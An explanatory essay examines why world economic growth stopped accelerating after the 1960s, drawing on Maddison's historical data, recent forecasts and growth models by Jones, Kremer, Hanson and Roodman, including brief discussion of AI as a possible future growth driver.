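# Why World Economic Growth Stopped Accelerating After the 1960s

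## What slowed after the 1960s, and by how much

World economic growth is the yearly increase in what all countries together produce. For most of recorded history it was close to zero. The rate climbed from about 1500 onwards, reached its highest sustained level in the quarter century after the Second World War, and has been lower ever since. Economists have at least six explanations, including falling birth rates and higher oil prices. They disagree partly because "slowdown" can refer to several changes that happened decades apart and in different places.

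### Basic terms

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP) in a year, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* defines GDP as the total value added in producing goods and services. A bakery contributes the price of its bread minus the price of the flour, so the flour isn't counted twice. Long-run series convert each country's currency to international dollars, a hypothetical unit that buys the same goods in every country. A haircut in Delhi then counts for about as much as a haircut in Boston, though it costs far less at the market exchange rate. This gives poorer countries a larger share of GWP than market exchange rates would, so world growth is higher in international dollars whenever poorer countries grow faster than rich ones.

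GWP equals population times output per person. If population grows at rate n and output per person at rate g, GWP grows at (1 + n)(1 + g) − 1, which for small rates is very nearly n + g.

Output per person can rise because people work more hours or use more machines, or because the same hours and machines yield more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital used to make it, isolates the second kind of gain. TFP growth equals output growth minus the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income. Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 3% and labour 1.5%, and capital earns a third of income and labour the rest. Capital and labour then contribute 1 percentage point each, leaving 1% for TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology, but also those of better management and measurement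 error.

Frontier economies are the countries with the highest productivity, so they cannot grow by copying richer ones. Their growth is therefore the closest thing to a direct measure of how fast new methods arrive. Economists usually use the United States to represent them. Broadberry and Fukao write in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World* that it overtook Britain between 1870 and 1913. It has remained the most productive large economy since.

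Growth accelerates when the percentage rate rises. An economy that grows 2% every year has stopped accelerating but has not slowed down, since it still doubles every 35 years and adds more output each year than the year before. The world's growth rate fell from 4.9% to 3.05% after 1973, which is a slowdown in the ordinary sense and lengthened the doubling time from about 14 years to 23. A rate that levels off needs a different explanation from one that drops. It likely levels off because a force that used to push it up has gone, or because a drag has grown enough to cancel that force out, whereas a drop presumably means that something changed near the time it happened.

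### The world totals

Most long-run figures go back to the economic historian Angus Maddison. His tables in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) give these averages, in per cent a year:

| Period | GWP | World population | World output per person | US output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 1820–70 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.34 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.82 |
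| 1913–50 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| 1950–73 | 4.90 | 1.93 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.86 |

Maddison warned that the evidence is sparser before 1950 and that estimates for years before 1820 rely more on conjecture. Those weak early figures strongly affect whether the early acceleration appears to follow a smooth hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises in step with the size of the economy, but they don't affect the last two rows.

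Between those two rows, GWP growth fell by 1.85 percentage points. Population growth fell by 0.31 points and growth in output per person by 1.51, and the small remainder comes from rounding and the product term in the formula. Slower population growth therefore directly accounts for about a sixth of the fall, and slower growth in output per person accounts for more than four-fifths.

Faster population growth in poor regions does not explain the slowdown in growth per person. It lowers the world's average growth even if no region's own growth changes, but it did so by about as much before 1973 as after. With the population share of each of Maddison's eight regions held at its level at the start of each period, growth per person is about 3.4% a year for 1950–73 and 1.9% for 1973–2001. Both rates are higher than the unadjusted ones, but the fall between them is still 1.5 points.

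The split is arithmetic, though, and does not establish what caused the slowdown. Fewer births change the working-age share of the population and, eventually, the number of potential researchers. Such effects would appear in the column for output per person, although their origin was demographic. The 0.3 points cover only the direct effect of adding people more slowly, and the total effect of slower population growth could be larger or smaller.

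Broadberry and Fukao advise readers to treat such estimates as broad trends and not to trust the second decimal. In their table, which draws mainly on the 2013 release of the Maddison Project (the group that maintains and revises the series), world output per person was 2,104 international dollars in 1950, 4,081 in 1973 and 7,814 in 2010. It therefore grew 2.9% a year up to 1973, the same as in Maddison's tables, and 1.8% a year afterwards. The second rate is higher than Maddison's 1.41% because it includes the years after 2001. A rough calculation that joins the two sets of figures at 2001 suggests that output per person grew nearly 3% a year from 2001 to 2010, close to the postwar pace.

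The latest release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), carries the country series to 2022. Its biggest change for recent decades is to the Chinese data. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that the release adopts Harry Wu's estimates, in which Chinese growth since 1952 is generally slower than in the official statistics, making the Chinese economy of the 1950s larger. This can't change the world decomposition much, because in Maddison's tables China made up less than 5% of world output in both 1950 and 1973, and 12% in 2001. If China's growth were a full percentage point lower in every year, world growth would be about 0.05 points lower before 1973 and a little under 0.1 points lower after. Even if China's share of world output in the 1950s was double Maddison's estimate, the effect would stay near a tenth of a point, compared with a fall of 1.85 points.

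The choice of baseline matters much more than any revision. The years 1950–73 followed two world wars and a depression, and part of their growth was recovery. Over 1913–73 as a whole, Maddison's levels give GWP growth of 3.0% a year, practically the same as the 3.05% that came after. On that view, the world economy returned to its twentieth-century average after an unusual boom, rather than slowing down in 1973. Growth per person still fell, from about 1.7% to 1.4%, but the drop is much smaller than when measured from the 2.9% of 1950–73. Even with the longer baseline, growth had been rising from one period to the next for centuries and then stopped rising.

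### The frontier, population and productivity turned at different dates

The earliest change was in the leading economies, where growth per person rose through the nineteenth century and then levelled off at a little under 2% a year, with no sign of acceleration in more than a century. Output per person in Britain, the leader at the time, grew about 0.3% a year in 1500–1820 and 1.3% in 1820–70. The United States reached 1.8% in 1870–1913 and has stayed around there. American growth was faster in 1950–73, at 2.45%, but this followed poor decades, and the average for 1913–73 was 1.9%, the same as for 1973–2001. In Broadberry and Fukao's figures, the average from 1973 to 2010, just after the financial crisis, is 1.6%, so there may be a mild decline at the end.

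World growth could keep accelerating for decades after growth at the frontier had levelled off because other countries were catching up. From 1950 to 1973, output per person grew 4% a year in western Europe and 8% in Japan. This was largely catch-up growth, which is fast growth in a poorer country that adopts methods already used in richer ones.

World population growth peaked in 1963. StatisticsTimes' *World population*, which relies on United Nations estimates, puts the peak at 2.28% a year and the rate for 2026 at 0.83%. The population is still growing, and is now about 8.3 billion. Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026) describes the same path, with growth below 1% by 2020. The UN projects that growth will fall to 0.5% by 2046 and that the population will be shrinking by 2084. The peak doesn't show in Maddison's averages because 1950–73 includes years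 on both sides of it, which is one reason population looks so unimportant in his last two rows. The fall in births also cannot have reduced the workforce by 1973, because children born in 1964 would not have started work until around 1980 or later.

Most people use "the slowdown" to mean the drop in productivity growth that occurred in nearly all the rich countries within a few years around 1973. Output per person is an imperfect measure of productivity, because it also depends on hours worked and the share of people in jobs, but it shows the same break clearly. Its growth fell from 4.05% to 1.88% a year in western Europe, from 8.06% to 2.14% in Japan and from 2.45% to 1.86% in the United States. The exact year is uncertain, because Maddison chose 1973 as a boundary for his tables, and averages over long periods cannot date a break within them. The American drop was by far the smallest of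 the three, so a theory based on American events has to explain why growth fell so much more abroad. A theory that applies only to countries catching up with the United States has to explain why American growth slowed too.

Confusing the end of acceleration with the 1973 drop in growth leads to bad arguments. The oil shock of that year is a poor explanation for the end of acceleration, because American growth per person had stopped rising some sixty years earlier. Steady American growth is also not proof that nothing happened, since world growth fell by 1.5 percentage points. If GWP had kept growing at 4.9% a year, the world would be far richer now, but its growth would still not be accelerating.

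### The 2020s

The 2020s began with a pandemic, and in 2026 a war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up energy prices. Forecasts for single years are therefore a poor guide to the long-run trend, and they are hard to compare with one another. In June the World Bank (2026) estimated world growth at 2.9% for 2025 and forecast 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027, which would be 0.4 points below the average of the 2010s. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave 3.5%, 3.1% and 3.4% for the same years, according to Hou Xintong's *IMF: Global Growth Lowered to 3.1% from Last Year* (2026). In December the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD had forecast 2.9% for 2026 in September, and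 it attributes the increase partly to the boom in AI investment.

Changing news explains some of the spread, but the World Bank and the IMF differ by 0.6 percentage points even on 2025, which was already over. Most of that gap arises because they weight countries differently. The World Bank's headline figure uses market exchange rates, which give more weight to slow-growing rich countries. The IMF's headline figure uses purchasing power, as international dollars do, and its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives the market-rate version in a separate table. Only the purchasing-power figures are comparable with Maddison's.

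Together, these figures reverse the earlier result. With GWP growing 3.1% in 2026 and population 0.83%, output per person grows about 2.3%. GWP growth is 1.8 points lower than in 1950–73, almost exactly the same fall as in 1973–2001. But this time population accounts for 1.1 points of the fall, or about three-fifths, and output per person for only 0.7. In 2025, when GWP grew faster, population's share was about four-fifths. Two years are weak evidence, and the price comparisons behind the IMF's weights are newer than Maddison's. Still, population growth has fallen by more than half since 1950–73, and no plausible change of weights would change that.

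Growth per person of 2.3% is well above the 1.41% of 1973–2001. Since the 1960s, growth has fallen, partly recovered, and then weakened again. The IMF puts average world growth for 2000–19 at 3.7%. Most of the recovery came from poorer countries, especially in Asia, and it does not mean that growth sped up in the most advanced economies. At the World Bank's market weights, output per person grows only about 1.7% in 2026.

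In January the World Bank (2026) wrote that the 2020s were on track to be the weakest decade for global growth since the 1960s. Here "since the 1960s" means since the record began. The World Bank's yearly series for world output, which Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* reproduces, begins in 1960, and its first growth rate is for 1961. The 1960s themselves were part of the fastest period ever measured. Over a longer record the 2020s look less weak, because even 2.5% a year is faster than the average of any period before 1950 in Maddison's tables.

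Official forecasters expect AI to raise growth modestly. The OECD estimates that it could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of individuals now use it every day at work. The top of that range would offset less than half of the 1.5-point fall in world growth per person after 1973. The World Bank is more hopeful about the next decade. In Lichtenberg's *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (2026), its chief economist, Indermit Gill, describes a well-managed scenario in which growth in the 2030s exceeds the average of the 2000s. Neither institution forecasts a return to the growth rates of 1950–73, let alone a new acceleration.

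### Six explanations

Each of the main explanations fits some of the changes better than others.

- The demographic transition, in which death rates fall and then birth rates, broke an old loop: more output had supported more people, and more people had found more ideas. It explains the population peak directly. It may also bear on the levelling-off at the frontier, since American population growth had already dropped from 2.8% a year in 1820–70 to 1.2% in 1913–50, but it is a poor fit for a sudden break in 1973.
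- New ideas may have become harder to find, so that ever more research is needed just to keep technology growing at the same rate. This is the most natural account of a frontier that holds at 2% while its research effort grows. It could add to the productivity drop, though it gives no reason for the date.
- As countries get richer, work and spending move to services whose productivity rises slowly, and the average slows with them (the Baumol effect). That is a gradual drag, which could have helped to hold down frontier growth and could account for part of the weakness after 1973.
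- Energy stopped getting cheaper and more abundant at the old pace when the oil shocks of the 1970s arrived. The timing matches the productivity drop very well and comes far too late for the levelling-off at the frontier.
- Rules on building, pollution and safety multiplied in the rich countries around 1970 and made new projects slower and more expensive. Here too the only candidate is the productivity drop, and countries regulated in different ways and at different times.
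- Western Europe and Japan had by the 1970s copied much of what they could from the United States, so their postwar catch-up ended. This could account for a large part of the fall in world growth per person and for the size of the drop outside America. It cannot explain anything about the frontier itself, which had no one to copy.

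## What growth models say would stop an acceleration

Most economists who model the long acceleration trace it to the way people find ideas and share them.

### Why ideas give increasing returns

The economist Charles Jones (2019) uses oral rehydration therapy to illustrate what economists call a nonrival good. Millions of children in poor countries used to die of diarrhoea, partly because parents withheld fluids. A few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save such children. The recipe is nonrival because any number of parents can use it at the same time without leaving less of it for others. The sugar is rival, since a spoonful given to one child cannot go to another.

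Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, works out what this means for production. A firm that wants to double its output of computer chips can build a second factory like the first, with the same machines and the same number of workers. It doesn't have to invent the chip again. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. That is what increasing returns to scale means. In the simplest version, output is

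Y = A^σ · L

where Y is output, A is the stock of ideas (or technology), L is the number of workers, and σ is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. If σ is 1, doubling both workers and ideas quadruples output.

Output per person is then A^σ, which depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. So if a larger population finds more ideas, each person becomes richer. Machines are different, because a country with twice as many people needs twice as many machines to keep everyone equally productive. Whether growth accelerates also depends on how fast people turn effort into ideas and whether extra output leads to extra people.

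### The idea equation

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the growth rate of technology as

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research effort, which economists usually measure by the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much faster technology improves when more of them work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve technology twice as fast. If λ is lower, they improve it less than twice as fast because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how quickly further percentage gains get harder as technology advances. If β is 2, the same number of researchers can achieve only a quarter of the earlier growth rate once A has doubled.

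Even when β is positive, researchers can add as much to technology in absolute terms as before, or more. When β is 1, each researcher adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive in absolute terms. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink, and Jones compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish have gone. He roughly estimates, from US productivity growth and research effort since the 1930s, that β is about 3 if λ is 1.

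If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, technology grows ever more slowly. Steady growth requires research effort to keep growing, and accelerating growth requires it to grow faster and faster. Over most of history, the obvious source of this additional effort was a growing population.

### When population follows output

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined the link from people to ideas with an assumption from Thomas Malthus. When income rose above subsistence, more children survived, and population grew until income was back where it had started. Land brings it back, because more workers on the same fields produce less each. With land included, output is

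Y = A^σ · L^α · (land)^(1−α)

where α is below 1 and, in a competitive economy, 1 − α is the share of income that goes to landowners. Land is fixed, so output per person is proportional to A^σ · L^(α−1). Set this equal to subsistence income and solve for the population:

L ∝ A^(σ/(1−α))

Now suppose that a constant fraction of people do research, so that R is proportional to L. Substituting into the idea equation gives

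growth rate of A ∝ A^(λσ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates when the exponent is positive. This happens when the strength of the feedback between population and ideas, λσ/(1−α), exceeds the drag from ideas becoming harder to find, β.

If λ and σ are 1 and the land share is one third, doubling technology lets the same land feed eight times as many people, including eight times as many researchers. If β is 2, each further percentage gain is four times as hard, so the growth rate doubles. If β is 3, each gain is eight times as hard, which exactly offsets the extra researchers, and the growth rate stays constant. If β is above 3, growth fades.

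Jones's modern estimate therefore puts the system right at the threshold, which implies thousands of years of growth at a constant rate. The growth rate wasn't constant, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong for the past. The land share may be too high. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate and uses one tenth in an alternative calculation with capital. Adding capital doesn't itself change the threshold, which is still λσ divided by the land share as long as capital grows in step with output. But a land share of one tenth raises the threshold to 10, which puts a β of 3 well inside the range where growth accelerates. With a land share of a quarter, growth accelerates only weakly. The population has to grow sixteenfold for the growth rate to double, whereas in Kremer's long population series the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to population.

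The other possible explanation is how research effort is measured. Kremer also fitted both exponents together, requiring the model to match the historical acceleration as well as modern technology growth of 2% a year with population growth of 1%. He got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, a fifth of Jones's figure. Much of the gap comes from what the two economists count. Kremer treats a fixed share of the population as inventors, so population growth of 1% a year has to account for all of the 2% growth in technology. Jones counts actual research effort, which has grown much faster than population without raising productivity growth. If the share of people who could do research also rose in earlier centuries, as literacy spread, the feedback was stronger than the fixed-share version implies, and a β of 3 is compatible with acceleration after all. No counts of researchers exist for 1600 to test this.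 The theory can reproduce the acceleration with believable numbers, but nobody would have predicted the acceleration from the modern American numbers.

Technology could have sped up its own growth without help from population only if β were negative, so that each percentage gain made the next one easier. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, doubling technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight to match the population record. With any negative β, growth would also have kept accelerating, and ever more quickly. But growth in income per person, which rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, did not rise by as much again over the twentieth.

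### How the link breaks

In the simple model, population catches up with technology instantly. In Kremer's fuller version, population grows at a limited rate that depends on income, so the acceleration eventually undermines itself. With a land share of one third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. Even at its 1963 peak, world population growth was only fast enough to match technology growth of about 0.8% a year. When technology grows faster than that, income rises. At low incomes, richer families had more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer, perhaps because parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more. Population growth then slows, so the model produces a demographic transition without any outside shock.

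*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes the change in terms of accumulable inputs, meaning inputs that grow because output grows. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Labour was accumulable while more food led to more people. In the countries that led the transition, this ended around 1880, when growth in output began to raise incomes instead of population.

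*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives a condition that shows how much this matters. It assumes that producers spend part of their output on research, so research does not depend directly on the number of people. Growth then accelerates if λσ/β plus the combined exponents of the accumulable inputs is greater than 1. (In Kremer's setting this is the earlier condition rearranged.) The paper puts λσ/β at about 0.32. With Kremer's alternative exponents, 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, the sum is 1.22, so growth accelerates. If labour is no longer accumulable, the sum falls to 0.62, well below the threshold, and acceleration ends even though part of output still goes to research. AI that did human work would in effect make labour accumulable again.

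What growth settles at after the break follows from the idea equation. Let population, and with it the number of researchers, grow at a fixed rate n. Technology can grow steadily only if R^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that λn equals β times the growth rate of A. Technology therefore grows at λn/β, and

long-run growth of output per person = λσn/β

These models are called semi-endogenous because they explain technology by research but take as given the population growth on which technology's long-run growth depends. With λ and σ at 1, β at 3 and population growing 1% a year, output per person grows 0.33% a year, about a sixth of the actual American rate. Jones attributes most of the difference to gains that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. In his account, the American rate has been steady partly by luck, because these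 temporary gains happened to offset slower population growth.

Kremer's version keeps land in the equation, which makes long-run growth per person (λσ/β − (1−α)) · n. For a growing population, this is positive exactly when λσ/(1−α) exceeds β. Growth accelerated under the same condition while population followed output, so the parameter values that produced the acceleration also make a growing population richer afterwards. Land earns a much smaller share of income in an industrial economy, and Jones leaves it out.

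The formula gives the long-run growth rate but not how quickly growth approaches it. Jones calculates the delay for an economy whose technology grows 2% a year when its long-run rate is 1%. Half of the excess is gone after 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2, his figure for computer chips. Researchers start work later than most people, so if β is 3, a fall in births in the mid-1960s would have most of its effect on growth in the decade or two after the late 1980s.

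If the number of researchers shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology is growing 1% a year when the research force starts to shrink by 1% a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3. Technology then never rises more than about 59% above its starting level, according to Jones's formula.

### Harder ideas and fewer births are one mechanism

The table compares the path of technology growth across the cases and shows why diminishing returns do not end an acceleration on their own. "Threshold" stands for λσ/(1−α).

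| | β is zero | β is positive but below the threshold | β is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population follows output | Accelerates | Accelerates | Fades |
| Population grows at a fixed rate | Accelerates | Settles at λn/β | Settles at λn/β |

In the middle column, ideas get harder to find at the same pace in both rows, so only the change in how population grows ends the acceleration. While population followed output, the number of researchers grew fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty, and it could have kept doing so indefinitely. But the first column shows that the change in population growth would not have been enough without diminishing returns, because a population that merely kept growing would have continued to raise the growth rate.

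The end of the acceleration therefore shouldn't be attributed partly to demographics and partly to ideas getting harder to find. Evidence that research is getting less productive is consistent with the demographic explanation, which needs a positive β. That evidence also doesn't show that harder ideas ended the acceleration, because ideas were presumably getting harder to find in 1700 too, when growth was still accelerating.

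Harder ideas are a separate explanation only if β itself rose. In the worked example, a jump from 2 to 4 would have ended the acceleration even if every family still had as many children as it could feed. It would also halve long-run growth in an economy where the link was already cut. This could have happened, for instance if the technologies of the nineteenth century were unusually easy to improve. But the evidence would have to show that difficulty began to rise faster at some point, not just that the ratio of results to researchers fell.

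### The fully endogenous alternative

Some growth theorists reject the link between long-run growth and population growth. Paul Romer's 1990 model and the first models of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt set β to zero, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. That fits badly with the twentieth century, when research effort multiplied without a similar increase in the growth rate.

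Jones (1998), in *Growth*, describes how later models, by Howitt, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others, get around this. In these models, a larger population also supports more kinds of products. If the number of products rises in proportion to population, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Growth can then continue without any population growth, and a permanent change in the share of people who do research permanently changes the growth rate.

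Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows in exact proportion to the population. If products grow more slowly, research per product rises and growth accelerates again. If they grow faster, research per product falls, and long-run growth depends on population growth after all. Peretto answered in 2020 with a model in which the balance arises on its own, because firms keep entering the market until research is spread thinly enough. Davidson takes the model seriously but finds some of its implications implausible. In the model, the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, and a legal ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time.

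There is also evidence against the idea. Jones points out that estimates of β are above zero for single products and firms, where these models require it to be zero. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two statistical comparisons, by Peter Kruse-Andersen and Dierk Herzer, in which semi-endogenous models fit recent data better. Davidson gives the semi-endogenous family about a 75% chance of being the right explanation of modern growth, which seems about right.

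The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) announced that Aghion and Howitt, of the rival school, would share half of that year's prize for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones. The prize does not settle the value of β. Jones shows that their model, in which firms keep improving product quality, leads to his own formula if each improvement is harder to make than the last.

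Semi-endogenous models have their own weakness, since they produce constant economic growth only if population growth is constant. Jones replies that people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so exponential growth is more natural for population than for schooling or machines. But birth rates are falling, and the models imply that economic growth will fall as a result. On this reading, the century of American growth near 2% was a transition between two regimes rather than a steady state.

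A third possibility is that there was no steady acceleration to stop. Davidson notes that most papers on growth over the very long run describe a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration before or after it. If that is right, growth at the frontier levelled off because the change was complete, though the drop after 1973 would still need an explanation.

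### What the other explanations have to change

The remaining four explanations need something that is not in the idea equation.

**Services.** A model of the shift to services needs several industries, each with its own technology. Jones suggests that β may differ between them, with ideas easy to find in semiconductors and much harder to find in education or construction. Suppose productivity grows 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If services go from 40% of the economy to 70%, average growth falls from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though productivity in each industry grows as fast as before. This slowdown, known as the Baumol effect, can stop an acceleration only if people keep moving their spending towards the slow industries.

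Kremer's model has no exhaustible resources, so energy must be added as an input. If energy has an exponent of 0.05, taken out of capital's 0.3, and its growth falls from 5% a year to 1%, output growth falls by 0.2 percentage points. Removing energy from the accumulable inputs lowers the earlier sum from 1.22 to 1.17, which is still well above 1. An energy limit is therefore too small to end an acceleration in this kind of model unless energy is a weak link, meaning a task or input that more of other things cannot replace. These exponents assume that firms can substitute other inputs for energy fairly easily, which they often can't do in the months after an oil shock.

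**Regulation.** Rules can make research less effective or keep firms from using its results. Either way, a single tightening lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If new rules halved the effectiveness of research, then with β at 3 technology would end up about a fifth lower than otherwise, and its growth would return to the old rate over a few decades. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) likewise finds that the efficiency and intensity of research affect levels and transitions, perhaps substantially, but not long-run growth. For regulation to hold growth down for half a century, rules would have to keep getting tighter, or the fully endogenous models would have to be right, in which rules adopted in a single decade can lower growth permanently.

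To account for catch-up, the model needs a second kind of country, which grows faster the further its productivity is below the frontier's. Suppose such a country's growth rate exceeds the frontier's by 0.4 percentage points for every 10% by which its productivity falls short. It grows 2 points faster than the frontier when its productivity is at half the frontier's level, and 0.8 points faster at 80%. Its growth therefore slows as it catches up, even if nothing goes wrong in either kind of country.

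These changes lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | When growth should weaken | Which countries | Which industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer births | Growth stops rising within decades of the transition, and drops once smaller generations reach working age | All that draw on the shared stock of ideas, whatever their own birth rates | All that depend on research |
| Harder ideas (a rise in β) | Gradually, with no special year | The frontier first, then its imitators | Those where research effort grows most for the same results |
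| Services | Gradually, as spending shifts | The richest first | None in particular, because only the average has to fall |
| Energy | Just after large price rises, with a recovery once energy is cheap again | Heavy users, especially importers | Energy-intensive ones |
| Regulation | Soon after rules tighten, then fading unless they go on tightening | Those that tightened most | The regulated ones |
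| End of catch-up | As each country nears the frontier | Western Europe and Japan, but not the United States | Those in which followers had been furthest behind |

The first row concerns the number of people who contribute to the world's common stock of ideas, so it does not predict that countries with more births grow faster. Jones warns against applying the model to single countries, since Luxembourg and Singapore did not get rich from the ideas of their own few researchers. The demographic explanation is hard to test because the world has only one such stock, and comparisons between modern countries provide little evidence for or against it.

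The timing of the productivity drop does not show whether energy, regulation or the end of catch-up caused it, but later growth is more informative. If energy was the cause, the drop should have reversed when oil became cheap again, whereas there is no reason to expect growth to speed up again in a country that has caught up.

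## Long-run population and output series

The main evidence for the population explanation is the history of the whole world, as far back as estimates go, because comparisons between modern countries can't settle whether it is right. If larger populations grew faster because they produced more new ideas, growth rates should have risen with population until fertility fell, and stopped rising some time after.

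### Curves that reach infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, whom Kremer describes as electrical engineers, fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. In exponential growth, people don't affect one another's growth rate. Two populations that each grow 2% a year also grow 2% a year when counted together. Von Foerster's team argued that people do affect one another, by competing for resources or copying innovations, and let the growth rate depend on their number:

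growth rate of N = s · N^B

N is population, and the team chose s and B to fit the data. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive, in which case N reaches infinity at a finite date. The team got a B of about 1 and a date of Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. That date has now passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

Actual growth did not fall behind the curve until the 1970s. When B is 1, the curve's growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth in the 1960s was about 2% a year, faster than the curve.

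Kremer supplied the economic theory that the curve lacked and tested it on population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. In his regression, each additional billion people is associated with an increase of about 0.52 percentage points in the annual population growth rate. The intercept is almost zero, so the growth rate is roughly proportional to population. When he estimated the exponent on population instead of fixing it at one, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and where he ended the series.

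The line fits poorly at the end of the series. For the 1980 population of 4.45 billion, it predicts growth of 2.3% a year, but the actual rate over the 1980s was 1.8%. Kremer attributes the gap to rising incomes, which reduce fertility, rather than to the wars and epidemics behind earlier dips. But he finds little evidence of a break at 1970 in a formal test when longer periods get more weight. The test had little chance of detecting one, because only two of his 37 periods begin in 1970 or later. If the data end in 1960, a test can detect a break at 1800, around the Industrial Revolution.

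A close fit is weak evidence for any particular curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world GDP from the year 1 to 1973. The curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation but reaches infinity in 1987, fourteen years after the last data point. The paper's preferred curve for GDP is steeper. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports faster-than-exponential growth of world GDP right up to 2000, although growth had by then been slower for 25 years. Thirty years of slower growth are easy to miss on a chart that covers two thousand years.

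### Growth without a feedback

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted much the same record without feedback, treating world output since two million BCE as the sum of separate economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Total growth speeds up whenever a faster-growing economy becomes larger than the slower ones. In his fit, the hunting economy doubled every 230,000 years. Farming doubled every 860 years and became the largest part around 4700 BCE, and industry doubled every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. Between farming and industry he needed a fourth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years. He found this mode hard to interpret, and it seems to serve only to make the transition slower.

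A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a hyperbola. Extra adjustable numbers nearly always give a closer fit, so the comparison doesn't show that growth occurred in distinct exponential modes.

If Hanson is right, growth stopped accelerating because industry had finished taking over from farming, not because of fertility. But his account does not fit the later slowdown well. A doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, which matches the 1950s and 1960s but not the roughly 3% since. His preferred version has old and new growth modes complementing each other, with a gradual transition. In that version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years and overtakes farming only in 2020, so world growth should still be rising towards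 11.6% a year.

The account also leaves open why a new mode appears when it does. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. In either case, the economy's size would still affect its growth rate, but in occasional jumps.

### Societies that could not share ideas

Kremer's other test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't depend on choosing a curve. Around 10,000 BCE the polar ice melted, and rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The people in these regions had started with similar technology and had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people find more ideas, the largest region should have advanced the most by then.

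The Old World, the largest of the five regions, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. In 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, though more than half of Australia is desert. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. If size had no effect on technology, the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 120.

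However, size may also have mattered in other ways. A larger region has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would help even if ideas didn't spread far. The model also fits the data badly. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer has to make the feedback about six times as strong as in his regressions, and the model still gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. I therefore read the five regions as evidence of no more than a probable link between population and technology.

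### Random paths

A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and if size affects growth, it changes all later growth too. Kremer's regression ignores this, because it treats the error in each period as separate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lets shocks arrive at every moment and carry forward. Roughly,

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

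where Y is GWP, B is the scale effect as before, and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay. In full, the change in Y over an instant dt is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

where dW is the random part and σ sets its size. Roodman chose this form of randomness because substituting X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists had already solved. The solution gives the probability of every later value of GWP from any starting value. He then looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the historical figures most probable, each one given the figure before it. When he tested the method on simulated histories, its estimates of B varied little more than a third as much as those from Kremer's method.

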